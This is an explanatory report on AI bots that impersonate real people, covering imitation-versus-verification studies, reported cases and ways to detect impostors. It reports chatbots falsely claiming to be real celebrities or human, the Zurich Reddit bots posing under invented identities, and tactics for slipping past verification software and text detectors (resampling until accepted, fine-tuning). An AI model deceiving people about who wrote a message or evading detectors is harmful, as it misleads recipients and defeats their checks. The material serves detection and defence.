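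Part of the effect of consistency may be geometric. If a target's reviews lie far apart, no text can lie close to all of them, however good the imitation. But consistency plausibly also makes a writer easier to imitate, since three samples are a much better guide to a fourth text when the writer always writes the same way.

The 100 targets were the most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, which made them the easiest to copy. Gemini would presumably have passed less often imitating ordinary reviewers.

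### News, emails, forums and blogs

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher pass rates for older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that imitated about 400 people. The researchers summarised a real text by each person and gave a model the summary and five other samples of that person's writing. The model wrote its own version of the text, and verification software compared the two.

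| Kind of writing | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The right-hand column gives reason to doubt that the acceptance rates in the left-hand column measure imitation of style. A model that has seen nothing by an author can't imitate that author's style, yet the software accepted more than nine in ten of its news articles. The most likely reason is that the model worked from a summary of the real article and so told the same story. Journalists often stick to one subject, so software trained on their work can learn to treat a shared subject as a sign of a shared author. Giving the model writing samples raised the acceptance of news articles by only two to four percentage points.

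Gupta and Ishihara avoided this problem by asking for reviews of a different kind of product. Zeng and Nini's study included three statistical methods that don't use embeddings. For these, they first replaced most nouns, verbs and adjectives with labels, which left mainly grammar and punctuation to compare.

Formal writing may be easier to imitate, because it leaves less room for personal habits. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025), software compared a 500-word passage with two continuations, one by the original author and one by a language model, and attributed to the author whichever had the smaller cosine distance from the passage. It was right about 81% of the time overall and every time with podcast transcripts, but only 55% of the time with academic articles, where guessing would get 50%. A person's chat messages are probably more like podcast transcripts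 than academic articles.

### When a stranger passes more easily than an imitation

Zeng and Nini tested GPT-4o's imitations of emails, text messages and tweets. The original emails came from employees of Enron, an American company whose messages became public after it collapsed. The model received samples of the target author's writing and a text by somebody else, and had to rewrite that text as the target author would have written it.

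Six verification methods then scored the results as likelihood ratios, the form forensic scientists prefer for presenting evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the measured similarity if the target wrote the text, divided by its probability if someone else did. A ratio of 10 supports the target's authorship, 1/10 counts against it, and 1 does neither.

Most of the imitations scored below 1. The methods rejected tweets most firmly and emails least firmly. One method, AdHominem, often gave scores near 1, which are inconclusive. The researchers tried four kinds of instructions, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them, and none worked consistently better than the rest.

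Two of the methods, LUAR and a similar program called STAR, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for the imitations, a relative increase equivalent to going from 50% to about 85%. Two of the statistical methods rejected the imitations slightly less reliably than the genuine texts by other people and were occasionally misled.

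Zeng and Nini think that LUAR and STAR may be picking up signs of machine writing. GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the targets' texts of the same length. Gupta and Ishihara's count of repeated sentences is consistent with this. The rewriting task may also have contributed, because any habits left over from the original text's writer would count against the imitation.

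*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) gives the clearest sign of a machine's own style. Sawant had a smaller model, Qwen 3 32B, imitate 50 bloggers and measured the results with LUAR. The paper reports similarities, which are converted here to distances by subtracting them from 1. Posts by the same blogger were 0.24 apart, posts by different bloggers were 0.37 apart, and the imitations were 0.49 to 0.52 from their targets. Imitations of two different bloggers were only 0.14 apart, closer than posts by the same blogger.

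The imitations did contain a trace of their targets. When Sawant compared them only with one another, two imitations of the same blogger were more alike than two imitations of different bloggers 92% of the time. The model changed its writing to suit each blogger, but all the imitations shared a style of its own.

Giving the model five sample posts instead of none reduced the distance from 0.516 to 0.492, a small fraction of the reduction needed. Sawant also tried an abstract style profile and a list of measurements such as average sentence length, but neither did better than the samples.

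None of these models was set up to fool the software. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports that deliberate impersonation attacks fooled a verification system in up to 78% of cases.

Even a weak imitator could do much better by trying repeatedly. LUAR is publicly available, so an operator could generate many versions of a message and send only one that the software accepts. If each version independently had a 2.5% chance of passing, as Claude's reviews did, at least one of 50 versions would pass with probability 1 − 0.975^50, or 72%. In practice the figure would be lower, because some targets are much harder than others and the chances wouldn't be independent. Selecting messages this way would also help only against the program the operator used to select them.

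### Not this person, or not a person

If LUAR partly detects machine writing, its verdicts may not show whether a message came from the person it appears to be from. An AI detector would rightly label a message human if your friend's brother wrote it to you from her phone. It might also rightly label a message machine-written if your friend asked ChatGPT to draft it, then read it and sent it herself, even though she meant every word.

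Authorship verification software and AI detectors can give opposite results for the same text. In Wang and colleagues' study, verification software attributed 95% of GPT-4o's imitations of news articles to the journalist being imitated, while GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, classified only 0.08% of them as human-written.

*Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested whether software can tell famous authors' writing from AI imitations. Three older models wrote poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts gave only the author's name and a topic, on the assumption that the models had already learned the style in training. Software trained on both real and imitated texts could tell them apart with 90% to 97% accuracy.

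Some of the differences would be obvious to a reader. On a 100-point scale for positive tone, Obama's real tweets had a median of 20, while the models' imitations scored between 78 and 97. Trump's real tweets also had a median of 20, but GPT-4o's imitations were far too positive, at 76, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were too negative, at 3. Friends in the experiments on acquaintances complained of the same kind of exaggeration.

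The models also reused the same words more than the real men did. Distinct words made up 9% of all the words in each man's real tweets, but only 1% to 3% in the imitations. This is probably partly because the models wrote only about the economy and health care. The result doesn't contradict Zeng and Nini, who measured variety within a single text, because a model can avoid repeating itself within one text and still write much the same thing three thousand times.

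This software could attribute a text only to the real author or to one particular language model, so it would have misattributed a parody of Trump written by a human comedian.

Gupta and Ishihara also trained software to sort reviews into seven groups, one for each of the six models and one for humans. Using only word counts, it was right about 87% of the time. But "I've", "it's" and "don't" each appear twice in the list of the most useful words, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. If so, the software was relying partly on apostrophe style, a difference an operator could remove with a single find-and-replace.

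### Ten words instead of 700

A 700-word review contains far more evidence of authorship than a ten-word chat message. Suppose your friend uses the word "just" once in every 50 words on average, and an impostor once in every 100. In 700 words, you would expect 14 uses from your friend and 7 from the impostor. If you guessed "friend" whenever you counted more than ten, you would be right about 86% of the time.

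A ten-word message would lack the word 82% of the time if your friend wrote it and 90% of the time if the impostor did. Your best strategy would be to guess "friend" when the word appears and "impostor" when it doesn't, which would be right 54% of the time. Real software combines hundreds of such clues, but each of them also gets weaker as messages get shorter.

Sawant's study shows the effect with real blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, twenty times the length of a ten-word message. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair 76% of the time with one post on each side of the comparison, and 96% of the time with five posts on each side.

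Most of the studies of short messages joined messages together to get enough text. Zeng and Nini required at least 1,000 words or punctuation marks from each writer of text messages, and they tested tweets in blocks of 500. Their results therefore apply to long exchanges, not to a single short message such as "Can you call me?"

The software sorted Alsadhan's tweets with about 95% accuracy or better, even though they averaged fewer than twenty words. But it had trained on thousands of examples from the same model answering the same prompts, and nobody who receives a strange text message has such examples.

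A recipient could wait for more text, since seventy ten-word messages contain as much as one review. But combining messages only helps if the same writer produced them all. If someone uses ChatGPT to answer half of their messages and types the rest, the software would be analyzing a mixture. The recipient may also have to act on the first message, before more arrive.

### Why readers accept what software rejects

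LUAR's result depends on many small writing habits across hundreds of words, while a reader notices a message's content and whether the supposed sender would plausibly have written it. Debbie Starbuck's friends and family had known her for years, but few people could describe how a friend or relative uses semicolons.

Gupta and Ishihara likewise say of their own results that a text that fails verification by a wide margin may still mislead ordinary readers, who seldom examine a message's style closely. Unlike a human recipient, software makes the same comparison whether or not anyone suspects an impostor, but somebody has to suspect one before they run it.

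Readers also have clues that the software doesn't receive. Before testing the text messages, Zeng and Nini removed emojis and shortened drawn-out words such as "soooo". A friend might recognise an imitation from those details, as some did when a bot overused emoji.

A language model is a poor substitute for either kind of judge. Sawant used one to judge whether an imitation and a real post could have the same author, regardless of topic. It classified 36% of the imitations from the most successful method as possibly by the same author, but only 30% of the blogger's real posts.

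### What fine-tuning might change

In these studies, every imitation with a known pass rate was made by prompting. Zeng and Nini left out fine-tuning because they thought it needed a lot of data and resources, although the fine-tuning in IMPersona cost less than $5 and produced the bots that friends found most convincing. Sawant suspects that only further training can overcome a model's own style, but didn't test this.

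There is some evidence that software can tell an imitation from the real author. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares ChatGPT with expert human writers, with 28 trained writers among the judges. When ChatGPT was only prompted, the trained writers preferred the humans' text. After it was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both the trained writers and general readers strongly preferred its text for faithfulness to the author's style. Fine-tuning removed quirks, such as too many clichés, that had made the prompted text recognisable as a machine's.

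A private person's message archive can contain almost as much text as an author's complete works. The full archives in IMPersona averaged about 13,000 replies, which at ten words each would be 130,000 words, the length of a long novel. Researchers are also studying how to use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power than full fine-tuning, both to imitate authors and to identify them, as in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026).

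Readers' preferences don't show whether a fine-tuned bot would fool verification software. If LUAR and STAR reject prompted imitations partly because the text looks machine-made, fine-tuning could remove that clue and leave only the target's personal habits to go by. A fair test would score the bot's messages and the target's real ones on the same scale, in blocks of the same length. It would also have to count copied sentences, since a model trained on only 500 messages could score well by repeating them.

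## What reported cases show about impersonation bots in use

Researchers who test an impersonation bot choose the target, count the judges and record which ones it fooled. Nobody keeps such records once a bot is in ordinary use, so what we know about those bots comes from journalists, officials and people who found one by accident. The cases differ in whether the recipient knew that a program was writing and whether the target had agreed to be imitated. For example, a chatbot of a pop star may deceive nobody, but the star has usually not consented to it. If you have an assistant answer your texts, you have consented, but your friends may all believe that you wrote the replies.

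### Labelled bots of real people

Character.AI is a website where users can create a chatbot character for others to talk to with only a name, a picture and a short description. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found that someone had made a character using the name and yearbook photo of his daughter Jennifer, who was killed by a former boyfriend in 2006, when she was eighteen. The profile described her as a video game journalist. After her uncle complained publicly, Character.AI deleted it and told reporters that the character broke the site's rule against impersonation. *Wired* and other outlets covered the case.

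Chats on the site carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. This character shared almost nothing with Jennifer Crecente except her name and face, and nobody who had known her would have mistaken it for her. Her family objected because somebody had used her identity without asking them.

A notice like that is outside the conversation, though, and the chatbot can contradict it. Reuters reported this on Meta's platforms in *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (August 2025). It found dozens of celebrity chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including versions of Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with Meta's chatbot tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Taylor Swift "parodies". In several weeks of testing, the bots often insisted they were the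 real actors and singers, flirted with the tester and proposed meeting in person. One of the Swift bots invited him to the singer's home in Nashville.

Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the celebrity characters were acceptable if they were labelled as parody, but some weren't. Meta deleted about a dozen, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story came out, and Stone wouldn't comment on the removals. He said the employee had made her bots for product testing. The counters on her bots showed more than 10 million interactions, but this total includes invented characters, such as "Lisa @ The Library", and one user can account for many interactions.

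The Reuters tester knew he was writing to a program, so his conversations are good evidence of what the bots claimed to be, but not of how many users believed them. The OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the case as an incident because the bots used real people's likenesses without permission. That reason doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the bots.

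At least one user of Meta's chatbots acted on such an invitation. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems had a fatal fall on his way to New York, where one of the chatbots had asked him to visit it. The bot was a variant of a persona Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, so it wasn't posing as a named person he could have looked up. His death is still a reason to doubt that a company can rely on users to know they are talking to a chatbot just because it openly offers the bot as one.

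*'No One Is Like This'* (Cole, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media on 12 November, describes the most recent case in this group, an experiment by Vanniall, an adult performer in New York. Some of her fans had told her that they "practised" talking to her with chatbots. Instead of using a ready-made character, she opened Muse, Meta's AI agent, pretended to be a fan who was nervous about meeting her at a convention, and asked it to play her.

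Muse first told Vanniall that it had no private details about her. It had found her Instagram follower count and an interview in *Wired*, from which it quoted her complaint that Meta allowed Muse to have sexual conversations while restricting human performers. It then agreed to stay in character as her until she ended the role-play. Muse declined to play a version of her that never refused anything, and declined again when she suggested that it could work out from her professional videos what she would agree to. But it was willing to create a "fictional" character identical to her, and the role-play became sexual.

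Vanniall was both the person being impersonated and the person chatting with the bot. She knew it was a bot, as would a fan who set up the same role-play, but she worried about what the fan might learn from it. At a recent convention, a drunk fan had ignored her refusals until she threatened to call security. She wanted to see how Muse would respond to someone who behaved like that, and found that it encouraged the behavior.

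Muse put this imitation together from public facts in one conversation. It may well have been good enough for a fan, who could compare it only with Vanniall's public persona. Her friends would presumably have noticed that it contained nothing beyond those public facts.

### Bots that answer from a person's own account

A case from the summer of 2026 is much closer to the example of the text about Saturday that might or might not come from your friend. *'This was not me'* (Collins, 2026) describes a long evening conversation between two TikTok users, Jessica and Grey. They discussed whether it was safe to take melatonin, a sleep aid, and Grey said she would check with her doctor. The next day Jessica found a new message from Grey's account: "This was not me messaging you I hate this." Grey wanted to know how to turn off the "AI messenger".

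Jessica admitted that she had suspected something was off, but she was still surprised, so she probably hadn't suspected a program. Another user's video about the conversation had over 860,000 views by 12 August (Miraflor, 2026, *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?*).

If the story is accurate, neither the recipient nor the target knew that a program was writing, which makes this the purest case of an impersonation bot in this section. The evidence for it is also among the weakest, consisting of screenshots and the two users' statements. A screenshot can prove that a message came from Grey's account, but not that a chatbot wrote it.

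TikTok offers an AI chatbot that answers private messages sent to businesses. According to *About Message Assistant*, a help page for advertisers last updated in May 2026, TikTok was then testing it with a limited number of verified business accounts in twelve countries, including the United States. The chatbot answers customers using product information that the business supplies. TikTok states that customers are told when they enter the chat that they are messaging a virtual assistant. If an employee types a reply, the chatbot pauses, then starts again after three minutes without activity from the business. Another TikTok help page from the same month describes simpler automatic messages, such as a welcome text or a fixed answer to a keyword, and says they are not available to general accounts.

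Neither tool fits Jessica's story well. A fixed keyword reply couldn't keep up a conversation about melatonin, and there is no reason a sales assistant would generate a promise to see a doctor. Jessica should also have seen a notice. Grey may have had a business account with the assistant switched on and working badly, or TikTok may have been testing something else. She may also have connected an outside program to her account and forgotten about it. Her phrase "AI messenger" suggests she had seen a label on her screen, which makes a real feature slightly more likely than a friend playing with her phone.

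In 1989, MGonz similarly answered people who were looking for Humphrys. But Humphrys had installed it himself and could log in to rescue a conversation, while Grey could only apologise the next day.

Most people who let a program write in their name do so by choice, and many check every word. Bustle's *Out Of Ctrl* describes people who use ChatGPT to write texts to friends. Whitney, who can be too blunt, uses it to adjust her tone, and consulted it before answering a best friend who had hurt her feelings. Another user removes long dashes because they would reveal that ChatGPT was used. Ella lost touch with a friend after receiving a message that seemed to her like a performance. "I didn't want a poem," she said, explaining that she had wanted to know her friend was thinking of her.

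A human decided to send each of these messages, so they don't quite come from an impersonation bot. The ChatGPT plugin for Apple Messages, however, can send replies that its user hasn't read. Whitney's friend would see the same name in the same thread whether Whitney had written the message herself, edited a draft or been asleep when the plugin sent it. A customer of a business on TikTok is entitled to more information about who is answering than a friend on Apple Messages gets.

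The target's consent therefore doesn't protect the recipient. It also makes the target responsible for the bot's mistakes. If you let an agent use your account and it accepts an invitation, your friend will expect you to turn up, and will be right to blame you if you don't.

### Bots of the dead

Relatives who order a chatbot of a dead person know that it is a chatbot. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (July 2026) describes start-ups that build these chatbots from emails, photos and voice recordings. Jack Manning, a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies such uses of language models, told CBS News that his family spent years on bake sales and charity runs to fund a volunteer project in memory of his sister, who died more than ten years ago. He thought technology might be able to help with that work.

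These recipients know the target as well as anyone does, but they aren't trying to catch a fake. A widow may find comfort in a bot despite its mistakes, but those mistakes would immediately give it away if she thought her husband was alive and writing to her. Someone could use the same emails to deceive people who hadn't heard about the death. Jamie Starbuck deceived his murdered wife's relatives this way, though he wrote the messages himself.

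### The false Rubio and other covert cases

In mid-June 2025, somebody impersonating US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov". CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the warning the department sent to all its embassies and consulates on 3 July. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and texted one an invitation to talk on Signal.

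The State Department confirmed that it was investigating but declined to say more. According to Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, one official anonymously told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". The department had an interest in playing down the attempts, but it also warned its staff and foreign governments, which it had less reason to do if it only wanted to avoid embarrassment.

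It isn't clear that any program wrote to these people as Rubio. The voicemails mimicked his voice, and the department attributed them to AI, but a person could have typed the text inviting someone to talk on Signal in a few seconds. The department did mention "AI-generated text and voice messages" in its warning, but in a sentence about what the impostor "likely aimed" to do. Neither CBS News nor Lee describes a chatbot holding a written conversation as Rubio. The display name, which looked like an official email address, didn't require AI either, because Signal users can type any display name they like, just as Usenet users could type any signature.

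Lee also describes an earlier case with the same uncertainty. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that politicians and business executives had received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts in her personal phone, which would have let them choose recipients who might expect to hear from her. Some people heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated, but the calls and messages didn't come from her number.

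The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), a public warning issued that December, describes the usual approach. The impostor sends a text, chats briefly about a subject the recipient knows well, and almost immediately proposes moving to an encrypted app. There the impostor may ask about trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. The impostor then asks for things such as money, a copy of a passport or an introduction to somebody else. The impostor also asks for an authentication code that connects the impostor's device to the recipient's contact list, which supplies the next targets.

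A current language model or a well-informed human could handle most of that conversation. The FBI calls the voice messages AI-generated but doesn't describe the texts that way. It gives no figures for how many people the impostors contacted or how many complied.

The most promising case from 2026 doesn't settle whether criminals already leave these conversations to chatbots. TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’* describes a woman who believed for a year that she was dating the singer Jon Bon Jovi. The headline blames "an AI scammer", which could mean a chatbot that wrote the messages, or a person who typed them and used AI to make pictures or a voice. If a chatbot wrote them, it kept up the impersonation for much longer than the three to ten minutes of the experiments on acquaintances. But unlike those acquaintances, the woman presumably didn't know how the real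 person texts his friends.

An experiment on Reddit gives firmer evidence that programs can write for months to people who have not been warned. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a group whose members invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts had invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the group's moderators about the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers wrote in a draft of their paper that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

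Some members may have had suspicions and kept quiet, since the group's rules discourage accusing others of bad faith. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the accounts and called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university said the researchers would not publish their results. None of the accounts, including the one posing as a trauma counsellor, imitated a particular person, so there were no friends who could notice that an account didn't sound like the real person.

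### What the official counts measure

Governments count impersonation fraud without separating programs from people. The best-known figures come from the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). It received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before. According to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026), nearly one in three fraud reports involved an imposter, and losses had almost tripled since 2020.

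These figures are broken down by whom the scammer claimed to be. People reported losing about $1 billion to scammers posing as businesses, often banks, and $920 million to scammers posing as government agencies. Reports of government impostors rose by 40%, partly because of texts demanding payment for motorway tolls. Most of this fraud imitates an organisation rather than one person's manner, and a scammer can send the same toll text to many phones without a chatbot.

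For the first time, the FBI's annual report on internet crime counted complaints that mentioned AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

| Count for 2025 | Reports | Reported losses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, imposter scams | over 1 million | $3.5 billion | whether a program wrote the messages |
| FBI, complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | what the AI did |
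| FBI, all internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | |

About 2% of complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 4% of the losses. PPC Land notes that the FBI now records AI as a separate descriptor, which can apply to any kind of fraud. The descriptor covers voice clones, forged identity documents and fake videos as well as text, so a complaint about a cloned voice would add to the same total as one about a chatbot. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI warned about chat generators and deepfakes together.

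iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%, to investment scams, some of which may have used a famous person's name. Impostors who posed as someone the victim knew can account for only part of the remaining $261 million, which covers every other kind of fraud in which a victim mentioned AI.

The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the better a chatbot imitates a person, the less likely they are to notice. People who have read about AI scams may also inflate the figures by blaming a chatbot for messages that a human typed, and nobody knows which error is larger.

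### Why the successes are missing

People can only report impostors they recognise. Agostino (2026), in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*, notes that victims lost no money in most reported imposter scams. This may be because most attempts fail, or because people who saw through the scam were more willing to report it than people who paid. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* said that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses, because many victims never come forward.

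A bot that only chats is even less likely to become publicly known, since nobody loses money. Suppose a thousand bots each write to a friend of the person they impersonate, and 900 fool the friend. One in ten of the friends who see through the bot says so publicly. Of the friends who are fooled, only one in 300 ever finds out and says so publicly. The public would then hear about ten failures and three successes, and might conclude that such bots work less than a quarter of the time, when they work nine times out of ten. I made these rates up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

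Even a large campaign can go unnoticed for a long time. When the FBI first warned about the fake officials in May 2025, it said their messages had begun that April. By December it had traced the activity back to 2023.

Reported cases also skew toward famous people. The false Rubio contacted five people and made headlines around the world, while someone who impersonated a plumber to five customers would probably not have been reported even locally. These cases differ from ordinary messages between friends, where an impersonation bot would probably meet the least suspicion. A foreign minister has staff who can check with the State Department, and someone who chats with a Taylor Swift bot has never received a real text from her to compare it with.

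Grey discovered the one reported conversation of that kind when she looked at her own messages. Otherwise, Jessica might have kept waiting to hear what the doctor said.

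## Detecting impersonation online: what recipients, platforms and laws can do

Jessica had to wait for Grey to tell her what was wrong. A recipient can find out sooner by checking, but the most obvious check is the least useful.

### Asking whether the partner is human

In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked chatbots on five companion services, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, if they were human. She quotes several of their answers in *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR). Pi replied that it was an AI, and a chatbot on Nastia said it was "not quite human". Another on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether she had been talking to "some sketchy characters lately". One on Nomi firmly claimed to be human. One on Kindroid said it was "mostly" human because it travelled through time.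 Two on Character.AI said yes, including one that was playing Oscar Wilde.

Seven chatbots are too few to estimate how often chatbots claim to be human, and some of these were staying in character. People who open a companion app also know they are talking to a program. Still, the answers show that a denial is weak evidence. If programs claim to be human five times in seven and people always do, the claim only lowers the odds that your partner is a program to five-sevenths of what they were before you asked. An admission is much stronger evidence, because few people pretend to be chatbots.

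Between friends it's the wrong question anyway, since a thief who has picked up your friend's phone can truthfully say that he is human.

### Asking what only the friend would know

Participants in IMPersona caught bots by asking about current events and about where their partner was, but those bots couldn't look anything up. Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps them answer questions about current events. The Messages plugin can search years of old texts, which helps with questions about past conversations.

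| Check | Does web search defeat it? | Do the target's old messages defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's match | yes | no |
| The weather outside your friend's window | yes, if the bot knows the town | no, though they may reveal the town |
| A trip that you both texted about | no | yes |
| Something you did together and never wrote about | no | no |
| A phrase you agreed on face to face | no | no, unless somebody typed it |
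| A call to the number you already have | no | no |

A good question for exposing an impersonator is about something that neither you nor the person being imitated ever wrote down, such as what went wrong with dinner on your last visit. It should also have many possible answers, because a bot guessing whether you came by train or by car will be right half the time.

You can also ask about something that never happened. If you write "how's your sister's new dog?" and there is no dog, your friend will ask what you mean. A language model may answer as if the dog exists, which reveals that it isn't your friend. A more cautious model may reply "what dog lol", and it may even have old messages showing that the family has only ever had cats.

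These questions also raise false alarms. Real friends forget dinners, and participants in IMPersona mistook the real person for a program in nearly three out of ten chats. A correct answer also proves little if the likely impostor was at the dinner too, as your friend's ex-husband might have been.

### Confirming somewhere else

You can check whether a text came from your friend by phoning her on the number you have had for years and asking, "Did you just text me about Saturday?" The check doesn't depend on how well the message imitated her, so a better language model doesn't help the impostor. He would need control of her phone line as well as her messages.

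If one message in 1,000 is false, and one impostor in 50 also controls the phone of the person being impersonated, then a message confirmed by calling that phone has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being false. These rates are hypothetical, but judging messages by their style was never nearly that reliable in the experiments on acquaintances.

The two channels have to be separate, though. If a thief has your friend's unlocked phone, he can answer her texts, her emails and every app on it. A number that arrives in the suspicious message is useless, for obvious reasons. And a call *from* your friend is weaker than a call *to* her, because criminals can clone a voice and fake the number that appears on your screen. When you dial, the phone network decides who picks up. (A criminal can sometimes persuade a phone company to move somebody's number to another SIM card, which is one way to be the impostor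 in 50.)

A call also lets you check whether your friend stands behind the message, which usually matters more than who typed it. Your friend may tell you that ChatGPT wrote the text and that Saturday is fine. The vice president at BBN made this kind of call, but to complain rather than to check.

When a call isn't possible, a phrase agreed in advance can partly replace it. Agreeing on it face to face and keeping it out of your messages prevents a bot with access to the archive from finding it there. Once your friend has typed the phrase in a chat, it is part of the archive and you need a new one. A correct reply shows only that the writer knows the phrase. But the arrangement makes the check less awkward, since someone who has agreed to be asked is unlikely to take offence.

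People won't call to check every text, so calling makes most sense for messages that ask for money, a login code or a secret. But a bot that never asks for anything may give its recipients no reason to call. Jessica and Grey, for example, were discussing melatonin.

### What a platform can tell from the account

A platform can't see who is typing either, but it has records that recipients don't. These show when somebody opened an account, which devices and places they log in from, and how quickly and at what hours they answer. They may also show that the same device runs many other accounts. If an account in your friend's name is two days old and shares a device with forty others, it is suspicious even if it writes just like your friend.

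At best, these records show that the person who had an account last month still controls it. They work against an impostor who opens a new account, as the false Rubio did on Signal, or who logs in to a stolen one from another country, but not against a program that the owner has installed. The Messages plugin runs on the user's own Mac, so the account, device and location are all genuine. Timing might still reveal such a program, for example if it replied within two seconds at four in the morning. But IMPersona slowed its bots to the target's typing speed, and any other operator can do the same.

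Apps with end-to-end encryption offer a stronger check. Signal computes a "safety number" from the encryption keys of both people in a chat, and they can compare the number on their phones. A match establishes that nobody is intercepting messages between the two accounts, but not who or what program wrote them. Signal shows a warning when the number changes, but this also happens when a friend sets up the app on a new phone, so people get used to ignoring the warning.

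### Labels, badges and proofs of personhood

A company that runs a chatbot itself can label the messages, because it knows that a program wrote them. TikTok promises to notify customers when a business uses TikTok's assistant. Recipients who see a label know that a program may be writing, but they can't conclude anything from a missing one, because an operator can send a chatbot's text through an ordinary account, where the system doesn't label it.

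Platforms check different things before granting a verification badge. A badge ties an account to a named person if the platform compared a passport with the account holder's face, but not if it only took a monthly payment.

A proof of personhood establishes that an account holder is a human who has enrolled only once, without necessarily revealing which human. World, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises with a metal sphere. The user's phone then stores a credential and can prove cryptographically to a website that its owner has enrolled, without revealing who the owner is. This would make it hard for one person to open ten thousand accounts on a discussion site, because he would need ten thousand people to enroll for him or sell him their credentials.

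A credential showing that its holder is human helps very little in judging who wrote the text about Saturday. An impostor is human too and can enrol. Your friend's credential is also still valid when she is asleep and the plugin is answering for her.

A phone could require a face scan before sending each message, to link the message to one person. That would establish that your friend was holding the phone and approved the text, which is more than any of the other methods can do. However, ChatGPT might still have written the text, and she might have approved it without reading all of it.

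### Detectors of machine-written text on short posts

Platforms could also use detectors of machine-written text, which, unlike authorship verification, need no samples from the supposed author. Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. But a single message contains very few words to measure.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimated how much of Reddit's text was machine-written. To avoid false alarms, the study counted a text as machine-written only if its score passed a threshold of 0.99, and it left out posts and comments shorter than 250 tokens, or roughly 190 English words. The highest share it reports for any community is 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. The share in r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. These figures are probably undercounts because the threshold is so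 strict, and they exclude short replies entirely.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a detector to check whether machine-written posts were hiding a decline in people asking each other for information. The paper calculated that the share of such posts would have to be about 5.1 percentage points higher in informational communities than in the others to cast doubt on its finding. The detector gave posts and comments from 2024–25 almost the same scores as those from 2021–22, most of which predate ChatGPT.

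This is decent evidence that machines weren't writing most of the posts, but it is much weaker evidence about comments. When the researchers tested their detector on text from four language models, it didn't reliably recognise machine-written comments. It also couldn't score the shortest posts in either period.

According to *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on short posts about disasters, a detector that works on essays or news may fail on short posts because the statistical cues there can be weak or even reversed. The paper also cites research which found that fine-tuning a model on people's social media posts sharply reduces the chance of detection. *When Detection Fails* (2025) describes the same danger. The IMPersona bots that friends found most convincing were also fine-tuned, on one person's messages.

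Detectors may have additional trouble with text that imitates a particular author. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) describes a "feature-inversion trap", in which a feature that usually points to a machine points to a human instead. One of its examples compares a passage by Mark Twain with an imitation by Llama-3.1-8B. The imitation is full of dialect and rambling sentences, which a detector is unlikely to have learned to associate with chatbots.

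A company can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark. In one well-known design, before picking each word, the program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and favours the green half. The division changes from word to word, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can count the green words to check for the watermark.

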